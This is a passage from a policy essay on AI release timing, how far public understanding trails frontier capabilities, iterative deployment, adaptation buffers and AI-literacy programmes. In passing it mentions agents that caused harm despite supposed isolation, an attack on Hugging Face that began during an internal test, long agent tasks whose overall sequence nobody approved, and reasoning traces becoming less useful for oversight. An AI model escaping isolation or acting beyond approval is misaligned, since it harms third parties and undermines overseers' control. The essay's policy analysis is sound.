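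To include this in the delay formula, let *s* be the chance that the same harm would happen anyway through another model. The delay is then worthwhile when *pq*(1 − *s*)*H* > *dB*. The worried person in the earlier example expected a three-month delay to prevent $12.5 billion of harm and lose $6 billion in benefits. If *s* is 60%, the expected harm prevented falls to $5 billion, which is less than the benefits lost. The delay is worthwhile only if *s* is below 52%.

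A lag of four months does not make *s* equal to one, because organisations can use the time to fix software, and an open-weight model that matches a closed one on a general benchmark may still be worse at the dangerous task. Mowshowitz argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei wants tighter controls on advanced chips for the same reason. But chip controls cannot remove models that people have already downloaded, so a long review makes most sense for a capability that competitors are unlikely to reach soon. Requiring approval is also easier to defend for a domestic open-weight release than for a hosted one, because officials can stop an open-weight release only before it happens.

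### Danger before release

An authority that examines only public releases would have missed many of the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test. Strict release checks might make this problem worse, since a company could use its best model internally to build the next one while waiting for approval.

Amodei proposes extending the rules to training and internal use. This would require a regulator to work inside companies continuously. Developers save many versions of a model as they train it, and a law would have to define which ones count as new. Covering every version could stall research, but if the law covers only finished models, a company can put off calling a model finished.

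California faced a similar problem with self-driving cars, which can hit a stranger during a test as easily as when carrying a paying passenger. The DMV requires a permit before a company tests on public streets, even with a safety driver, but not for tests on a private track. A comparable rule for AI would let a company experiment freely on isolated computers but require permission before it connected a highly capable agent to the internet. Inspectors would have to check that the computers were isolated, because several of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were supposed to be.

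## How far does public understanding trail what AI can do?

Public understanding of AI can fall behind for three reasons. Developers can use new models before the public can, usually by a matter of months. People misjudge the systems already available. And people who work with the strongest systems every day see abilities that those with weaker systems, or none, don't. Surveys suggest that Americans rate today's AI about as highly as insiders do, but that the two groups disagree sharply about how fast it will improve.

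### What developers have before everyone else

Mathematics provides some of the best-dated examples because companies announce results there before they release the model. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year below 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. The programmer and blogger Willison quoted a researcher involved as saying that people at a frontier laboratory usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". This result, however, surprised even many of OpenAI's own researchers.

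In 2026, the lag was about four months for Anthropic's Mythos-class models, from February to June, and at least a month for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 August, Willison (2026) linked to OpenAI's results on ten mathematical problems, obtained with "an internal version of Astra", and OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. Both figures are minimums, because a company may use a model for some time before mentioning it.

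Customers don't always get the model they have read about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse on them than an earlier preview, according to The Decoder. People who followed the announcement closely would have expected too much of the product.

OpenAI gave the public its fullest look at an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had produced. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts include claimed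 solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and to a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which it already sells. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Navier–Stokes work had taken many agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. The public can learn more about what is coming from the cheaper method, because many customers could afford three hours of computing once OpenAI released the model.

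The 372 families amount to about nine for every 100 problems posed. That is only a rough success rate, since one problem can lead to several results and OpenAI chose which ones were significant enough to publish. It is still more informative than the August announcement. At the time, Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

The day after publishing 722 AI-written math papers, OpenAI removed three because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or important. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings,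 and OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Outsiders could check the proofs, but OpenAI had not released the model and gave no date for doing so.

### How much a few months matter

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months, a person whose view rests on systems *L* months old understates it by a factor of

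2^(*L*/*D*).

With *D* = 4, a lag of 4 months gives a factor of 2, and a lag of 12 months gives a factor of 8. Suppose someone last tried the best available system a year ago, when it could complete a one-hour task about half the time. By this formula, the best system today would complete an eight-hour task about as often.

The figure of four months comes from recent readings of METR's data. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 89 days for the period since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. These differences matter more as the lag grows:

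| Age of the systems a person has in mind | *D* = 3 months | *D* = 4 months | *D* = 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 256 | 64 | 13 |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks mainly involve software, so the trend may not apply to nursing or law. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful.

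Progress also comes in jumps. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks an AI model had been shown to complete with 80% success were ones that take people 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic already had that model in April, so the published record then was about half of what its best model could do.

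### Do people misjudge today's systems?

The large surveys mostly measure attitudes, and people can answer without knowing what any AI system can do. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Gallup poll in May found that 71% would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant (El País (Uruguay), *A pesar de lo que parece*). Someone might object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use.

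Surveys usually ask people to rate their own understanding of AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and over half said they had a good understanding of what AI is. That share has barely changed over several years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI. AI systems have changed greatly in that time, so people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their knowledge is current.

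To test this properly, researchers would ask people whether a released system can do a particular task and compare their answers with measured results. The closest substitute is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared the American public with Anthropic's staff. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees between 9 and 12 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

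The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each thought that current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. This is evidence that the public has some idea of what AI can do. But both groups could be wrong, and individuals may err in opposite directions even when the group averages are similar.

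An earlier survey, which YouGov ran for Anthropic in November and December 2025, also found that many Americans think AI is already very capable. About 75% of the 51,993 respondents, all aged 16 and over, rated AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks they thought it did best. People who avoid AI may therefore think fairly highly of its abilities.

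The best-known comparison of experts and the public, by the Pew Research Center, measured hopes more than knowledge. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October, and published the results in April 2025. It asked whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

| Area | Experts who expected a positive effect | US adults who did |
|---|---|---|
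| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |

People may worry about jobs because they expect AI to be extremely capable. In the same surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* objects that people who work on a technology tend to like it. The objection is reasonable for the questions on benefits, where a career in AI might affect the answer as much as knowledge does.

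### Expectations about the future

Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Nine in ten staff thought AI would carry out a research study on its own by 2027, but 38% of the public agreed. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

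TecnoAndroid concludes from this pattern that seeing secret models doesn't fully explain why staff are more optimistic. If it did, they would probably also rate today's AI much more highly, but they mainly expect faster improvement. They may be right, since they have watched several models improve from the inside, but they also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations. Anthropic published the survey ten days before filing the public prospectus for its stock-market listing.

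The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

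The three groups gave similar median forecasts for the end of 2026, with the public at three hours, the experts at 3.4 and the superforecasters at 3.5. Mythos Preview reached that range before the survey closed. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two answers imply roughly one doubling every eight years. The experts' answers imply one every three years, and the superforecasters' one every 20 months. These rates are approximate because the medians come from separate questions and may belong to different people.

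Even the superforecasters therefore expected progress to slow to about a fifth of its recent pace. If the doubling time stayed at four months, a model would have passed eight hours around late October 2026. Progress may well slow, but it would have to slow very abruptly for the public's date to be right.

The AI Index compared 68 forecasts from the same panel. On questions about capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time, and where they differed, it expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The median expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's figure was 10%. (The report's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, but this contradicts its own data.)

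Experts are also revising their expectations faster than the public is. The institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale from one to ten, on which the credit card scores seven and electricity eight. Over nine months, the average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times, but by only 0.07 among the public. The public panel is weighted to resemble the US population, but it consists largely of people who had taken an active part in earlier studies, so less engaged Americans may have changed their views even less.

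News may still have some effect on public expectations. In September 2026, Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about a Nobel-level discovery, and 44% expected one by 2030, five points more than in August. Sampling error alone would not easily explain a change that large. It came after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and in the same month as the Navier–Stokes claim, but other differences between the surveys could also have contributed.

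### Who uses the strongest systems

About half of American adults use a chatbot and a quarter use one daily, according to Pew figures cited by El País. In the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, more than a third of adults reported using generative AI in the previous three months. An engineer who runs several agents all day and a pensioner who once asked a free chatbot for a recipe can both count as users in these totals.

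How often people report using AI varies with education and age. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 US adults, 46% of those with postgraduate degrees said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 20% of those with a high school education or less. The share was 37% among people aged 30 to 49 and 19% among those 65 and over. Pew could only count interactions that people recognised, so it missed much of the AI inside maps, search results and shopping sites.

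Surveys usually ask how often people use AI, not which model they use or whether they pay for it, so it is hard to measure how many people have tried the strongest systems. Someone on ChatGPT's free plan could have used it every day in the week GPT-6 Astra came out without using the new model. Even fewer people use agents. The Business Standard column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global workforce survey by the consultancy PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents.

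Comparisons between countries give mixed results. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But this was an online survey, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Data on whole populations, however, show more AI use in richer countries. The survey shows that some workers in poorer countries are enthusiastic users, but not that most people there have better access.

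People who use AI at work expect more from it. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 56% of Americans who regularly used AI at work thought it could do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Only 28% of people who had never used AI tools thought so, compared with 96% of Anthropic's staff. Using AI may raise people's expectations, but people who already expect a lot from it are also more likely to try it.

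Anthropic's staff have larger AI budgets than most workers and often get to try models before release. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, estimates that it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Its staff can therefore describe what heavy use is like, but their experience is a less reliable guide to what will happen in a hospital or on a building site, where much of the work is physical and a chatbot can't do it.

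### Overestimates and expert errors

The public overestimates AI in some respects. Sacher and colleagues used people's answers to calculate the economic growth they implicitly expected in 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults, more than double the previous year's actual growth of 2.2%, and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. Few US adults would probably have given 5.4% if asked directly. The result shows that people can doubt AI's abilities and still expect too much of its economic effects.

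People may also give an agent more independence than it can handle. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, later found that agents built on leading models failed many simple jobs when working alone but did considerably better with help from skilled people. Anyone who read Altman's prediction as a description of existing agents would have expected too much of them, though Upwork's result will soon be out of date.

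People's experience in a job seems to affect how much of it they think AI can do. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and found that people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. Senior people may have harder jobs, or they may notice mistakes that a beginner would miss.

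Experts have also predicted AI progress poorly, mostly by expecting too little. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

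An earlier tournament is stronger evidence because it covered several tests. In 2022, experts and superforecasters predicted how well language models would do in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the models beat their forecasts on all three. The superforecasters were further off than the experts (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). By 2026, the superforecasters had become more optimistic than the experts about long software tasks.

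The public has sometimes been closer to the truth than experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The public gave a higher probability than the experts did of this happening by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, Navier–Stokes. If the proof holds up, the public's forecast for 2030 was better than the experts'.

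Expert opinion is therefore an imperfect standard for judging public knowledge. If experts also underestimate progress, the gap between public and expert opinion will usually be smaller than the public's error. Surveys can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of one question about future scenarios, because panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each one was (*Introducing LEAP*).

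### Why the gap lasts

AI's abilities are uneven, so personal experience is a poor guide to them. The best models can answer difficult mathematics questions but still fail to tell the time from a clock. In one study cited by El País, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Someone who saw those answers would reasonably conclude that AI was repetitive, but would learn nothing about its skill at finding software flaws. Users may also miss an improvement after an upgrade, because a new model may be far better at research but write a shopping list exactly as the old one did.

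Companies choose what to reveal, which makes it harder for the public to understand what AI can do. In September 2026, OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems but did not say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. The advisory group asked AI companies to publish such results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid using the results as marketing. In October, OpenAI supplied the proofs and estimates of the computing used, but not the model's name or the prompts. Keeping unrepaired software flaws secret protects the public, but it is less clear how withholding the name of a mathematics model would.

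News coverage tends to spread a claim before anyone has checked it. Mathematicians can take months or years to review a major proof, but reporters covered the 722 manuscripts within a day. Many readers will have seen the original number, and probably far fewer learned that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next morning or soon after. More coverage has made people more aware of AI. In 2025, 47% of American adults had heard "a lot" about it, up from 26% in 2022, though the question didn't cover what they had heard.

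Distrust also leads people to discount accurate information. Only 15% of respondents in YouGov's survey for Anthropic trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and deploying the technology. Some scepticism is sensible, because the companies know the most about new models and also profit when people think those models are powerful. But it can also make a truthful warning about a dangerous ability sound like advertising.

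## What prepares people for a new capability?

People can prepare for a new AI capability by using an early version of it, by building defences before it spreads, or by learning about it from a course or a warning. OpenAI bases its release policy on the first method. Policy researchers have argued for making better use of the time before a capability spreads, and governments mostly pay for training. There is little evidence that any of these methods works. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called efforts to make societies resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

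### Learning from use

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, is the fullest early account of iterative deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than people. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one. It would let people experience the technology's benefits and problems, governments write rules, and society decide what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The company hoped to avoid situations where the world had only one chance to get things right.

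In March 2025, OpenAI said it had once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly become powerful. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and planned to make each one safe by learning from the one before. Altman (2026) gave the latest full restatement of this policy in *Our principles*, published in April, writing that society has to understand and integrate each level of capability, and that this "requires time". He also extended the policy to society-wide defences, such as medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens, and accepted that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade users' freedom for resilience.

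In July 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the long-running model whose internal use it had paused. It turned the model's failures into new tests and restored access after strengthening the safeguards.

Iterative deployment prepares people only if each model is a modest step beyond the last, its harms are visible, people have time to respond before the next model arrives, and the developer can undo a bad release. Events in 2026 cast doubt on all four conditions.

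Frequent releases can help people adjust by keeping each increase in capability small. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about half between launches (2^(2.3/4) ≈ 1.5). Someone who tries every new model might find that manageable, but a school that reviews its homework rules once a year faces an eightfold increase between reviews.

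A small improvement can also make a difficult task practical. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 11% of attacks, while one that succeeds 95% of the time completes about 60%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a modest gain on a test could greatly increase the danger.

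Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman now describes quicker improvements from one model to the next and said of the Hugging Face attack, "Okay, we're in a different league now".

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes the more basic objection that predictable progress is no safer if the predicted outcome is itself dangerous. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. OpenAI would answer that practice with weaker systems helps, which is true as long as the lessons still apply to stronger ones. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 post that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

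Millions of users quickly find a chatbot's offensive answers and false claims, and they can post screenshots. They are less likely to notice what an agent does over several days. OpenAI warned in a July post that every action in a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces something nobody would have approved. Developers may also become less able to see problems. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Greg Brockman's concern that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Slow harms, such as students losing a skill they no longer practise, produce no single incident to report.

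**Time to respond.** A developer can change a filter in days, but a legislature takes longer to act. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added protections such as seat belts. The comparison is less reassuring than OpenAI intends, because US federal rules required seat belts in new cars only from 1968, 60 years after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* acknowledges a debate over whether society will have a chance to adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, according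 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

Developers can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but they can't undo the harm to someone whose data an attacker has already stolen. Customers also build products and working habits around a model, so withdrawing it becomes more disruptive the longer it has been on sale.

OpenAI's 2025 post allowed for these problems. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit it to trusted users or release only tools the model had helped build. OpenAI later limited Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities to trusted users. Its November 2026 proposal for capability thresholds went further and didn't mention iterative deployment. Thresholds and iterative deployment are compatible, since a company could prove its safeguards at each threshold and learn from use in between, but OpenAI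 now accepts that some lessons have to be learned before release.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the company relied on learning from mistakes for too long. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he argued that "the time for trial and error is over" and that AI needs safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

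Robinson's comparison with aviation partly supports OpenAI, because many aviation rules came from crash investigations. But those investigations were independent, and regulators could require every airline to apply the lessons. An AI company that investigates its own failure can keep the details private, so its competitors may repeat the mistake.

### Risks that people did not agree to

People who volunteer for a medical trial must give informed consent and can leave. An AI company's customers consent more weakly by accepting its terms of service, but Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. Altman told Politico in October that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency, according to Business Standard's *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He may be right that the trade is worthwhile,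 but the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

Altman replies that the alternative would leave a single laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Defenders of iterative deployment can add that secrecy leaves people unprepared. If a capability will spread anyway, people may first encounter it when someone uses it against them.

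That is a good argument for telling people about a capability early, but not always for releasing it to everyone. A bank can play customers a recording of a cloned voice without giving them a voice-cloning tool. For a dangerous capability, a demonstration and a restricted release could provide much of the same warning at lower risk.

There is some experimental evidence that people who try an AI tool are more likely to use it later. In a 2023 study in *Science*, MIT economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and randomly assigned some of them access to ChatGPT. Two weeks later, those given access were twice as likely as the others to report using ChatGPT at work, and after two months they were still 1.6 times as likely. Concern and excitement about AI rose only temporarily.

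A short trial can therefore start a lasting habit. The study did not test whether participants learned to recognise the tool's mistakes or prepare for a stronger version.

### Adaptation buffers

A capability that is very expensive when it first appears usually becomes cheap. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that society should use the time in between, which she called an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee what bad actors will be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available.

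Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable model of the day, so a government can keep track of them. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, and every year more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, the cost halves about every seven months.

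A government that tried to block access permanently would therefore have to watch more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though weapons makers depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Software has no comparable bottleneck once someone publishes a model's weights.

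Toner still supports temporary limits, because they lengthen the buffer. Stan (2026) reported one example, the staggered launch of GPT-5.6, in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The buffer can also start earlier if forecasts improve. One way to improve them is to run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people can carry out a dangerous task with a model than without it.

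Bernardi and colleagues describe what society could do with the time. They trace harm through five stages: a developer builds a system, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use succeeds and wider damage follows. Limits on training or release act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, and they illustrate it with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff:

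- **Avoid:** The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to target.
- **Defend:** It trains staff to spot the emails, flags suspicious messages and gives few people access to the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy:** It limits the damage after a break-in, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones.

These measures can keep working whether the criminal uses a closed American model or a free Chinese one. They also don't restrict honest users, whereas a filter on virology questions might hinder medical researchers. But adaptation moves much of the cost from the developer to everyone else, such as a school that has to buy new security software.

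Governments also need to know which parts of society are least prepared. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome a society wants to protect and then measuring the capacities thought to produce it. It distinguishes coping, which preserves an existing system, from adapting, which may mean replacing it. For example, a school is coping with essay-writing models if it bans them from homework, and adapting if it changes how it assesses students. A ban is quicker to introduce, but the next model may make it impossible to enforce.

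### How long would a hospital or bank have?

The first of Anthropic's Mythos models dates from February 2026. About eight months later, Anthropic said that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Most defenders had only the last six of those months to prepare, because Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April.

GLM-5.3 still needs expensive hardware, though criminals can rent the hardware. Toner estimated that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only "a couple of years" later. That would make the capability cheap for individuals around early 2028. Her estimate is rough and predates these models, so cautious planners should allow for an earlier date.

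Six months is a short time for repairing software. Google's security researchers normally give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. If the vendor takes all 90 days, about three of the six months remain to find the flaw and install the repair everywhere.

In March 2017, Microsoft issued a fix for a Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack used 59 days later. The digital agency of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had told NHS trusts to install the fix, but many had not done so. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

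To use the buffer after Mythos, institutions would have needed to do at least the following:

| Institution | In the six months from April to October 2026 | By early 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | List connected equipment, install urgent fixes, isolate scanners and pumps that cannot be repaired, and practise a day on paper records | Replace equipment whose makers no longer support it |
| Banks | Search their own software with the best model available, repair payment systems first, and agree how to warn other banks | Replace old core systems and rehearse long outages |
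| Schools | Require a second login step, keep an offline copy of pupil records, and ask software suppliers for repair dates | Join a shared security service |
| Local governments | Protect water controls and emergency call systems, and prepare a manual way to pay benefits | Replace unsupported systems and fund a regional response team |

A large bank may already have staff for most of these jobs, but a small school district probably has to ask a supplier. If the district sets its budget once a year, the buffer could end before the district can spend any money. Institutions outside Project Glasswing also could not search their software with Mythos, so many would have needed public money to hire someone.

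Toner accepts that the strategy may not always work. Several threats could arrive at once, or critical services could prove too difficult to fix in time. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is even less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control. Even for ordinary misuse, software fixes can't protect people from some capabilities. If a model can imitate a relative's voice, for example, the person who answers the phone needs to know what to do.

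### The EU's duty to teach staff about AI

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that developed or used AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended this duty on 27 July 2026, and companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff and other people who operate AI systems for them.

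The EU's member governments wanted to make the duty voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted something more prescriptive, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm calls the compromise an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) says companies do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence.

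The new wording makes the duty easier to meet and compliance harder to judge, since a company could offer a poor course and argue that it had taken a measure. But the original standard was also vague, and an inspector would have struggled to decide what was "sufficient" for a nurse or a warehouse manager.

Neither version does much for people affected by AI systems. The AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons", but employers have to train only the people who run the systems. A bank must support the training of an employee who uses AI to assess loans, but Article 4 doesn't require it to teach the applicant how to question a refusal.

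### National programmes

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young people. It created a White House task force, a national student competition called the Presidential AI Challenge, and plans for teacher training and partnerships with companies. These activities could introduce many children to AI, but counting students or sponsors doesn't measure whether anyone learned to judge an AI system's answers.

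In June 2025, the UK government and a group of companies promised to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and in January 2026 they raised the target to 10 million. The government reported that about a million courses had been delivered by then. That figure measures only participation. One person can take several courses, and a short lesson on writing prompts may do nothing to prepare a worker for an agent that can do half the job.

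Singapore subsidises both training and access to AI tools. Since May 2024, citizens aged 40 and over have received an extra S$4,000 in credit for approved courses, not all of them about AI. In the 2026 budget, the government announced six months of free access to premium AI tools for people who take selected AI courses. Students in many programmes practise on free models that lag behind the best ones, so this access should give participants a more accurate idea of current systems. Course enrolments alone would not show whether it does.

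All three programmes focus on people who will use AI, mainly at school or work. That makes sense as economic policy, but it leaves out many retired people. Workers whose employers use AI to make decisions about them also need different lessons.

### Do courses and warnings work?

Controlled trials give mixed results, while studies without a comparison group tend to look more encouraging. In Hong Kong, Siu-Cheung Kong and colleagues tested 120 university students before and after a seven-hour AI course and found that their understanding had improved. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not rule out that the students did better because they had seen similar questions before. Even when people do understand AI better, that doesn't guarantee they will make better decisions.

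In a 2025 study, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned high-school students to read either a short text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it, or no text. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions. A longer course with practice might do better, but this result is a reason not to rely on a short text alone.

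Training for a narrow task looks more promising. In a 2025 study of 664 people by Katie Gray and colleagues, participants with ordinary face-recognition ability identified 31% of computer-generated faces without training and 51% after five minutes of instruction on common errors, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Trained people still missed about half the fakes, and the training will become less useful as image generators stop making those errors.

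Training can be much less effective in everyday work. Grant Ho and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health to different kinds of phishing training or to none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, the trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. This is the strongest evidence here on how institutions should use lead time, because the study was large and measured what people did. A hospital would probably gain more from limiting what someone can access with one stolen password than from more training of this kind.

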